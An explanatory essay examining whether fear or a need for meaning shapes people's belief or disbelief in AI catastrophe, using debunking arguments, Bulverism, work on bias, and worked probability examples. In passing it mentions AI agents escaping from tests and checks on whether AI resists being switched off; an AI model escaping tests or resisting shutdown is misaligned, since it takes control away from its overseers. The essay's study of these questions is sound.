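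### How can the end of the world be a comfort?

Billet suggests that people can better tolerate threats that distress others if they think their own actions matter and expect a utopia afterwards. He told DW there is evidence that end-of-the-world beliefs "help us cope with an uncertain world." The survey partly fits this, because people who thought they had some influence, or thought the end would be good, were more willing to tolerate global risks. People can tolerate a risk without feeling calm about it, though. Those who expected the end soon were more afraid of global risks, so any comfort seems to come from what they expect afterwards or from their own part in events.

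Other people may enjoy predictions of doom. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) discusses an Ipsos poll from May 2012, in which one in seven people around the world said the end was near. Some expected it that December, when the Mayan calendar would reset. Few seem to have lost sleep over it or taken out large loans they never expected to repay, which suggests that most didn't really believe it.

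Most people have nothing to look forward to in an AI catastrophe. A few podcast guests thought that AI could carry life from Earth into space even if humans died out, but Koçak and colleagues class this view as optimistic. Belief in AI catastrophe can, however, give people a role. Imagine Tomas, who is 23, lonely and bored with his job at a bank. He reads about the danger from AI, joins a local discussion group on it, makes friends there and finds work as a safety researcher. He now thinks he may help to save eight billion lives. If he came across a convincing argument that AI was safe, he would have reason to be relieved, but he might also lose his job, some of his friends and his sense of purpose. That would give him a motive to look for flaws in the argument.

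People who blame disbelief on fear assume that disbelief is more comforting. It probably is for Helen, the nurse who feels helpless, but Tomas may find it more comforting to go on believing. The same wish to feel better could therefore make Helen underestimate the danger and Tomas overestimate it.

However, very few believers are in Tomas's position. Most of the voters who expect extinction don't count AI among their top two issues, and they probably don't have a job, a group of friends or a mission that depends on the danger being real. A need for meaning might help explain why some campaigners are so committed, but it can't easily explain why tens of millions of people tell pollsters that extinction is likely.

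The role may have drawbacks as well as benefits, even for campaigners. It does for some of Igor Ivanov's clients, who are too anxious to do their work on AI safety.

### How close is the parallel with prophecy?

Belief in AI catastrophe resembles religious beliefs about the end times in several ways. In both, the end is near and will affect everyone, and a small group recognized it before others did. Many people who warn of AI catastrophe also think AI could bring enormous benefits if handled well, so they see the future as either ruin or something close to paradise.

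But people who believe in AI catastrophe don't expect to be spared, and they think humans will cause the disaster and could prevent it. In the survey by Billet and colleagues, people who expected God to bring about the end were less willing to support extreme measures against global risks, whereas PauseAI wants governments to impose a halt.

People who worry about AI also often state probabilities, such as Geoffrey Hinton's 10% within a decade. This leaves room for being wrong, which a prophecy usually doesn't, but a probability that low is also hard to refute. If someone thinks the true chance over the next decade is equally likely to be 10% or zero, and humanity survives the decade, their confidence in the 10% figure should fall only from 50% to about 47%, because survival was likely either way. If the two options were 90% and zero, their confidence in the 90% figure should fall to about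 9%.

Andreessen's complaint is therefore partly fair, since ten years of survival would be only weak evidence against a forecast like Hinton's. Believers can answer it by also making predictions that people could check before any catastrophe, such as whether AI systems will resist being switched off in tests.

Another difference may be that people change their minds about AI in response to evidence, as Yoshua Bengio did. On Fridman's podcast, the odds that a conclusion about AI was pessimistic were about 47% higher after ChatGPT's release. But this figure covers all kinds of AI risk, and the increase could also have come from Fridman inviting different guests or the public becoming more pessimistic.

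But Bengio and the podcast's guests became more worried. A better test is whether believers become less worried when they see reassuring evidence. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and thinks an upcoming safety test is equally likely to go well or badly. If a bad result would raise her estimate to 30%, a good one should lower it to 10%, because the two must average to her current estimate. If a good result would leave her at 20%, she isn't treating the evidence fairly. The same test applies to sceptics. In one project that Koçak and colleagues describe, experts with opposing views on AI risk talked for several months, but their views barely converged. That could mean both groups were stubborn, or that they had already heard each other's best arguments.

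Believers also often say they hope they are wrong, and Bengio wishes on some days that he could dismiss the danger. Some act as though they take the danger seriously. Hinton and Jacob Coxon both left jobs at leading AI companies before speaking out. Voters who call extinction likely but worry more about other issues seem more like the people in the 2012 poll about the Mayan calendar, most of whom did less about their belief. But people who hope they are wrong can still have a motive for believing. Tomas sincerely wants humanity to survive, yet he would lose a great deal if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

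### Do the two charges cancel out?

Fear might make some people reject the idea of AI catastrophe while a need for meaning makes others accept it, so both accusations could be true. Neither side can settle the dispute by repeating its own. A critic can call the believers a cult, PauseAI can answer that the critic finds this explanation comforting, and the critic can reply that belonging to PauseAI is comforting too.

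Experiments could help show whether fear increases or decreases belief in AI catastrophe. In the proposed experiment with a breathing exercise, for example, lower estimates of the risk from the calmer group would suggest that fear had been increasing belief.

To test whether a need for meaning leads people to believe in AI catastrophe, researchers could first ask participants how much purpose they feel in their lives. Half would then write about the people and work that matter most to them, while the other half described their route to the shops. Everyone would read the same argument about AI and estimate the chance of catastrophe. If writing about what matters lowered the estimates, mainly among people who had said their lives lacked purpose, that would support the idea that a need for meaning contributes to the belief.

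Researchers could also follow people who lose jobs in AI safety because a project runs out of money. If their estimates of the danger fell over the next year relative to those of colleagues who kept their jobs, their work or their friends there may have helped sustain the belief. The study would need to exclude people who resigned, since some would have left because they had already stopped believing.

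The evidence so far slightly favours the view that fear raises belief in AI catastrophe among the general public, mostly because frightened people tend to judge other dangers as greater. There is hardly any evidence either way about people like Tomas, who have built their lives around the danger.

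## If fear shaped a belief, is that a reason to give it up?

A belief can be true even if fear helped cause it. But fear's influence may be a reason to hold the belief less confidently, depending on how strong that influence was and whether the person has good reasons for the belief that don't depend on fear. If many people disbelieve in AI catastrophe out of fear, their disbelief is weaker evidence that the danger is small, but it isn't evidence that the danger is large.

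### Marx's skin and Lewis's bank balance

In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane (2011) discusses the suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that reportedly causes self-loathing. Kahane thinks it would be absurd to doubt Marx's claims for this reason, even if the diagnosis is right. Anyone who wants to reject them has to find flaws in the reasons Marx gave. Someone who judges a claim by its origins and ignores the reasons for it commits what philosophers call the "genetic fallacy."

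The writer C. S. Lewis made a similar complaint in a 1940s essay, in a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints. Suppose Lewis has done his accounts and believes he has plenty of money in the bank, and a friend wonders whether this is wishful thinking. Lewis says the friend can find out only by working through the sum, not by studying Lewis's state of mind. If the sum is wrong, the friend can then look for a psychological explanation of the mistake.

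Lewis thought that people had stopped checking whether a man was wrong. They assumed he was and went straight to explaining "how he became so silly". Lewis called this "Bulverism", after an imaginary inventor. A commenter on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes a later line from the essay, in which Lewis says that in Bulverism we attribute the other man's beliefs to causes and our own to reasons.

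A campaigner commits Bulverism by telling a sceptic that she is afraid before answering her objection, and a sceptic commits it by calling the campaigner's group a cult before answering its arguments.

Lewis's bank balance is an easy case, though, because anyone with the receipts can check it. Once they have, it doesn't matter what he hoped to find. Nobody can check the chance of AI catastrophe this way. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun have all considered the arguments and still disagree. Someone who can't settle the question alone has to rely partly on other people's judgment, so it matters whether fear has distorted it.

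### The debunking argument

Kahane argues that the origins of a belief sometimes count against it. In his example, a belief chosen by flipping a coin is unjustified because the coin has no connection with the truth. He calls a process "off track" if it doesn't respond to whether the belief is true, and says that people who learn that such a process produced their belief can't reasonably go on holding it as before.

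An argument of this kind is a debunking argument. According to Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, philosophers have used them in debates about subjects as different as colour, free will, mathematics and religion. With fear as the suspect cause, Kahane's version looks like this:

1. Fear explains why this person disbelieves in AI catastrophe.
2. Fear does not track whether AI catastrophe is likely.
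3. So this person's disbelief is unjustified.

Debunking a sceptic's belief about AI shows that the sceptic isn't justified in holding it. Kahane points out that this doesn't show that the belief is false, or that anyone would be justified in believing the opposite. The sceptic should therefore be unsure, but has no reason yet to agree with the campaigners.

Debunking arguments can also work against both sides of a dispute. Just as someone can argue that people disbelieve in AI catastrophe because they are afraid, someone else can argue that people believe in it because they are anxious. Both arguments could succeed against different people.

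### Did fear do the work?

The fact that fear helped cause a belief isn't by itself a reason to give it up. Kahane imagines that if Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity. His lack of musical talent would then be one cause of his belief, but this wouldn't be a reason to doubt the theory.

*On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (Yarandi, 2023) gives the example of a child whose parent promises him a toy if he learns how litmus paper works. He finds out that vinegar turns it red. He wouldn't have learned this if he hadn't wanted the toy, but wanting it didn't distort what he saw. Fear can work the same way. A woman who has trouble sleeping after reading about AI might spend a month studying the subject and conclude that the danger is small. Fear made her look into it, but her conclusion may have come from the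 evidence.

Fear may also start a belief that good reasons later support. A man might dismiss the idea of extinction in a panic, then come across strong arguments against it and keep disbelieving because of them. Kahane distinguishes this from rationalization, in which the motive also leads the person to choose those arguments. So to show that someone's disbelief is unjustified, a campaigner would need to show that it was based on fear instead of evidence, both at first and afterwards.

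One possible sign that fear shaped a belief is that the person examines alarming claims closely and lets reassuring ones pass. But people also have a good reason to be stricter with claims they find unlikely. A maths teacher who sees a proof that 1 equals 2 will look for the mistake, but won't bother checking a proof that 2 plus 2 equals 4. Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in ten thousand should likewise be suspicious of an argument that it is likely.

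A fairer comparison uses a claim that is equally surprising but pleasant, such as that AI will let people live to 500. If she criticizes that claim just as closely, she is probably hard to convince in general. If she accepts it after reading a headline but demands a detailed mechanism for extinction, her wishes are probably affecting her judgment. Even then, those wishes might come from enthusiasm for technology rather than fear.

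Another sign is confidence that doesn't change when the stated reason for it weakens. Suppose a man says he doubts AI will cause human extinction mainly because people could switch a dangerous system off, then admits that a campaigner has a good answer to this. His estimate of the risk should rise at least a little. If it doesn't, the off switch wasn't really his main reason, though the real one could be anything.

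Disbelief that eases when someone offers a remedy is stronger evidence of fear. Suppose Helen, the nurse who can't think of anything she could do about AI, puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, then raises it to 5% after learning that nurses' unions have a realistic way to help bring about a treaty. A workable remedy makes a catastrophe less likely, so if she were reasoning calmly, her estimate would have fallen or stayed the same. Fear explains the change well, because believing in the danger is less frightening now that there is something she could do about it.

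But it isn't conclusive, because she may trust a speaker more when he offers a practical plan, or she may have disliked the remedies she had heard of before. To rule out these explanations, the same speaker could offer some people a plan they could join and others an equally promising plan that only governments could carry out. If helplessness was causing the disbelief, the disbelief should ease mainly among those who could join.

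### When doubt only looks like fear

Joan, a retired teacher, has lived through many predictions of disaster. She remembers warnings that overpopulation would starve hundreds of millions of people in the 1970s, and that the Mayan calendar marked the end of the world in 2012. She guesses that about one such warning in a hundred comes true, so she puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 1%.

A campaigner who spent an afternoon with Joan might easily conclude that she was in denial. Twice, Joan raises an objection, hears a good reply and doesn't change her estimate. She declines to borrow a 300-page book on the subject and would rather talk about her garden.

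But Joan expected the campaigner to have good replies, because the people who made the failed predictions had them too. Her doubt never depended on the details, so answering her objections doesn't weaken it much. And if she thinks 99 out of 100 books like this one are wrong, she has a sensible reason not to read it.

Joan's reasoning has two flaws. If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to record it, so every such prediction that anyone can look back on has failed. That makes the record less reassuring than it seems, though it is still some evidence, because many prophets also predicted lesser disasters that people would have survived and noticed. Joan also treats AI like any other doomsday prediction, when the reasons for worrying about it may be better than the reasons for worrying about the Mayan calendar. Someone could point out both flaws to her without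 mentioning fear.

Unlike a frightened person, Joan should be just as dismissive of predictions that AI will bring paradise or that the world will end in 300 years. She should also be able to say what would make AI different from the earlier cases. If she said last year that she would worry once AI systems began escaping from tests, but didn't worry when OpenAI's agents did so, that would look more like motivated reasoning. A single conversation is unlikely to reveal these differences.

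### Can fear track danger?

Fear often tracks danger well. A hiker who hears a rattle in the grass and freezes is usually right to do so. An experienced nurse may feel uneasy about a patient before she can say what is wrong, because she has seen many patients deteriorate and recognizes the pattern.

No AI catastrophe has ever happened, so nobody has learned from experience whether their fear of one is accurate. Fear also depends heavily on how vivid and close a danger seems, which is a poor guide to how likely it is. So a person who believes in AI catastrophe mainly because the idea frightens them is relying on a feeling that is weak evidence of the odds.

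It matters how fear leads to disbelief. One way is that a person finds the thought of extinction unbearable and escapes it by deciding it is false. This could be even less reliable than flipping a coin, because stronger evidence of danger would frighten people more, and more of them might then escape into disbelief just when it was least justified.

Fear can also shape a belief by making people check a warning more critically, as they often do when it threatens them. A frightened reader may spot a real gap in the argument that an unworried one would miss. If she would have accepted the danger after finding no gap, her disbelief tracks the truth despite the fear.

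Kahane's example of bias suggests how to tell these apart. A doting mother thinks whatever her son does is admirable, and would think the same if he did the opposite. We can likewise ask whether a frightened sceptic would still disbelieve in human extinction from AI if the evidence for it were much stronger.

Most people in the laboratory weren't like the doting mother. In the first four of Engelmann and colleagues' experiments with shocks and losses, people called a pattern harmless 78.1% of the time when it was harmless and 30.2% of the time when it wasn't. Despite the bias, they were about 2.6 times as likely to give the comforting answer when it was true as when it was false.

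The prospect of AI catastrophe might affect people differently, since the evidence is less clear and the outcome much worse. But if fear usually shifts judgment only this much, evidence can still strongly influence what people believe, and Kahane's argument requires that it have no influence. We could then conclude at most that frightened sceptics are somewhat too confident.

### Do good reasons survive?

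Suppose Helen knows LeCun's argument that AI systems won't try to preserve themselves unless people build them to, but she disbelieves in human extinction from AI because the idea frightens her. Someone defending her disbelief could say that her fear doesn't matter, because it doesn't make the argument any weaker.

Kahane distinguishes whether a person's belief is justified from whether it could be. If Helen would still disbelieve in human extinction from AI after someone refuted LeCun's argument, then the argument isn't what supports her disbelief, and she is a bit like a student who copied the right answer. Other people still have to judge the argument on its merits, whatever Helen's reasons are.

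Kahane also thinks that a belief's origins matter most when people have no further reasons to give and rely on intuition. He has moral beliefs in mind, but estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe usually rest partly on intuition too. A person can defend many steps in an argument about AI, but the final figure, whether 1% or 20%, is usually partly a hunch, and so is the feeling that the idea is absurd. Fear could easily affect such a hunch, and there may be no independent argument to replace it.

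Philosophers disagree about how much we should worry when we find such an influence on our own beliefs. The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a certain philosophical distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and the pattern disturbed him because having gone to Oxford was no reason to think the distinction sound.

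Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, sets out several ways to dismiss Cohen's worry, including one from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Dworkin thinks that if your evidence is good, you can keep your belief and count yourself lucky that your upbringing led you to it. A sceptic could similarly say that fear happened to push her towards the truth.

Vavova thinks this can't be right in general, and uses an imaginary experiment to show why. You watch a video, then read data suggesting that pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill elderly patients. This convinces you, and you buy your grandmother a puppy. The researchers then email you to say that they hid messages in the video for half of the participants, which made those participants find the data compelling. They won't tell you whether you were one of them.

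It would be silly to reply that pet therapy clearly works, so you must have been in the other half. That reply relies on the judgment the email gave you reason to doubt. The researcher who sent it doesn't need to worry. Someone might have tampered with her mind too, but she has no evidence that anyone did, whereas you know there is a 50% chance that yours was tampered with.

Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't depend on the belief or on the arguments for it. By this standard, a sceptic who has only heard that fear can bias people is much like the researcher. A sceptic who notices that she has closed three articles about AI just as they reached the worst part is closer to the person with the puppy.

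In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) first distinguishes a cause of a belief from a ground for it. His memory that a friend's baby is called Owen explains why he thinks the baby is a boy, and also supports that conclusion. Fear of extinction might explain a belief without supporting it. But according to Vavova, White thinks such influences are worrying only because they point to disagreement. On this view, Cohen should worry because clever people at Harvard disagreed with him, and his choice of university gives him no further reason to worry. Vavova answers that if a dictator brainwashed everyone into the same opinion, nobody would disagree, but people who found out would still have reason to doubt the opinion.

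This dispute matters less for AI, because well-informed people already give very different estimates of the risk. On White's view, that disagreement gives both sceptics and believers a reason to be less certain, whether or not either group is afraid.

Fear can make a person reason badly even if the evidence about AI is so unclear that both doubt and belief are reasonable. Vavova allows that two people can perhaps draw different conclusions from the same evidence without either being irrational. But each has their own standards, and wishful thinking can make them break those standards. For example, a man who otherwise never trusts forecasts more than ten years ahead breaks his own standard if he relies on one that says AI will remain harmless until 2080.

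Vavova says there is no general rule for how much a person should change their estimate, because it depends on how likely it is that the influence affected them and by how much. Suppose Helen puts the chance of catastrophe at 2%. She thinks there is an even chance that fear lowered her estimate, and that if it did, she would otherwise have said 4%. She should then move to 3%, halfway between the two, which would still leave her a sceptic.

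Helen also needs to know which way fear pushed her estimate because, as Vavova points out, people generally can't correct for an influence without knowing what it did to them. Fear may lower some people's estimates and raise others', so knowing only that she was afraid might give her a reason to be less sure of her 2%, but not to raise it.

### Diagnosing other people

Campaigners want people to examine themselves, but they also want to explain why others disagree with them. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) examines four ways of concluding that an opponent is biased.

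Some people assume they are right and conclude that anyone who disagrees is wrong. If that person is as clever and well informed as they are, they reason, the mistake must come from bias. Ballantyne rejects this inference because it would let anyone dismiss any opponent, including one who knows far more. A. Nobody's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum comes close to making it, since it treats the argument for AI catastrophe as sound and every objection as a sign of bias.

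Suspecting bias is more reasonable when the evidence leaves no room for doubt. Members of the Flat Earth Society have seen photographs of the Earth from space and still think it is flat, so something other than evidence probably explains their belief. The case for AI catastrophe is much less conclusive than those photographs, and Ballantyne thinks few of the disagreements people care about involve evidence this strong.

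A specific biasing factor can also be a reason to discount an opinion. Suppose you are at a school music contest and think that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man next to you thinks the opposite, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can reasonably discount his opinion, because most parents can't judge their own children fairly. But if he were also a professional contest judge trained to avoid favouritism, you would have less reason to discount it.

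This is the most promising approach for someone who makes the charge, but the campaigner needs good reason to think that fear lowers people's estimates of this kind of danger, that this sceptic is afraid, and that nothing offsets the fear. Fatherhood is easier to establish than hidden fear, and its effect is better known. Ballantyne adds that people tend not to look for anything that might offset a bias in someone they disagree with, so they easily conclude that nothing does. For example, a campaigner may never ask whether the sceptic has spent years forecasting risks for a living, which might offset the fear.

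The last approach is to argue that one side must be biased, and that it is the other side. PauseAI's supporters could say that they have faced their fear, so people who disagree with them must be avoiding it. Ballantyne thinks psychology gives us good reason to distrust this argument. People see bias much more readily in others than in themselves, a tendency psychologists call the "bias blind spot". They judge others by their behavior, but they check themselves for bias by introspection, which usually can't detect it. When they have tried hard to be fair, they also take the effort as proof that they succeeded.

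People also tend to suspect bias simply because someone disagrees with them. In one study that Ballantyne describes, American and Canadian students rated how far self-interest had biased the US president's decision to invade Iraq. Opponents of the invasion rated him as more biased than supporters did, though neither group had special access to his motives. Similarly, whether someone thinks sceptics are frightened may depend mostly on whether they think the sceptics are wrong.

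Ballantyne thinks we can sometimes call other people biased, but less often than we would like. If we can't explain away the people who disagree with us, he thinks we should be less confident in our controversial opinions.

### What is a frightened sceptic's opinion worth?

If fear made many people disbelieve in AI catastrophe, we could estimate how much weaker their disbelief would be as evidence against it.

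Suppose the risk of AI catastrophe is either low or high. An informed person who isn't affected by fear disbelieves in AI catastrophe with probability 0.8 if the risk is low and 0.3 if it is high. These numbers are invented to describe someone with decent but far from perfect judgment. Dividing 0.8 by 0.3 gives about 2.7, so this person's disbelief favours low risk by about 2.7 to 1. If we first thought low and high risk equally likely, we should now be about 73% confident that the risk is low.

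Now suppose fear makes half of all people disbelieve whatever the truth is, while the other half judge as before. If the risk is low, the chance that a randomly chosen person disbelieves is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If it is high, the chance is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. The ratio of these chances falls to about 1.4 to 1, so our confidence that the risk is low should be about 58%.

The same calculation applies to believers. A person unaffected by fear believes with probability 0.2 if the risk is low and 0.7 if it is high. If fear makes half of all people believe regardless of the risk, these probabilities rise to 0.6 and 0.85.

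| Opinion | Chance of it if risk is low | Chance of it if risk is high | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disbelief, nobody affected by fear | 0.80 | 0.30 | Low risk, 2.7 to 1 |
| Disbelief, when fear makes half disbelieve | 0.90 | 0.65 | Low risk, 1.4 to 1 |
| Belief, nobody affected by fear | 0.20 | 0.70 | High risk, 3.5 to 1 |
| Belief, when fear makes half believe | 0.60 | 0.85 | High risk, 1.4 to 1 |

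Disbelief never becomes evidence of danger, no matter how many people fear affects in this way. If it affected everyone, the ratio would fall to 1 to 1, and their disbelief would not be evidence either way. Even if the charge is true, it doesn't support a campaigner who treats widespread doubt as a sign that the danger is real.

There could be an exception if fear causes more disbelief when the danger is greater, perhaps because the evidence is then more frightening. Disbelief could then be evidence of danger, but only if the effect were very large. With these numbers, even if fear made nobody disbelieve when the risk was low, it would have to make more than 71% of people disbelieve when the risk was high. No research on frightening warnings has found an effect nearly that strong.

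It also matters which way fear pushes people. If it makes half of them disbelieve whatever the risk, people are still 3.5 times as likely to believe when the risk is high as when it is low (0.35 against 0.10). So if fear pushed people only towards disbelief, we should give more weight to a believer's opinion than to a sceptic's. If fear instead made half of them believe whatever the risk, a sceptic's opinion would still favour low risk by 2.7 to 1, but a believer's would favour high risk by only 1.4 to 1. Nobody knows enough about the effects of fear to make either adjustment with confidence.

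These figures apply only to opinions that we take on trust. If a frightened sceptic finds a real mistake in an argument for AI catastrophe, we can check the mistake ourselves, and the sceptic's fear is no reason to discount it. Opinions also count for less when they aren't independent. Ten sceptics who all got their view from the same newspaper column add little evidence beyond the column itself.

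### Suspecting fear in oneself

Helen can't tell by introspection whether fear has affected her judgment. Ballantyne compares people in this position to a pilot who knows that thin air at high altitude can impair her reasoning even though she feels clear-headed. Repeating her fuel calculation won't help much, since she would be using the same possibly impaired reasoning. She needs an oxygen detector, or some other check that the altitude doesn't affect.

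Yarandi argues that a suspicion like Helen's can be a good reason to check a belief without being a good enough reason to drop it. He imagines a historian, Jane, who learns that someone has replaced documents with forgeries in one of her city's 800 or more libraries. She shouldn't give up her conclusions on that basis, but it makes sense to phone the library she used. She does, and learns that forgeries had replaced more than 90% of its historical documents, which is a far better reason to give up her conclusions. On Yarandi's view, the first piece of news gives her a reason to phone but doesn't oblige her to. Likewise, Helen, who works night shifts and has two children, isn't doing anything wrong if she never looks further into AI.

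If she does want to check, she could write down her estimate and what would change it before reading more, so that it is harder to change her standards later. She could also rewrite an argument so that it concerns a danger to another species on another planet, then ask a friend, who might notice errors she would miss, whether the reasoning holds up.

Psychologists often advise people to argue against their own first judgment. Ballantyne warns that this can backfire, because the harder people try to think of opposing arguments, the more they may convince themselves they were right. Helen might do better to look for one or two strong arguments for AI catastrophe than to struggle to list ten. She could get them from someone who believes in the danger, who will probably put them better than she would.

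She could also compare her estimates at different times. If she says 1% just after reading something frightening and 6% when she is calm, with no new information in between, fear may be lowering her estimate. If the figures are reversed, fear may be raising it. One pair of estimates could easily differ by chance, but with several pairs she would have some idea of which way to correct.

She may find that she just doesn't want to think about it. In that case, she can say that she hasn't looked into it, instead of saying that the experts are exaggerating, which she has no way of knowing.
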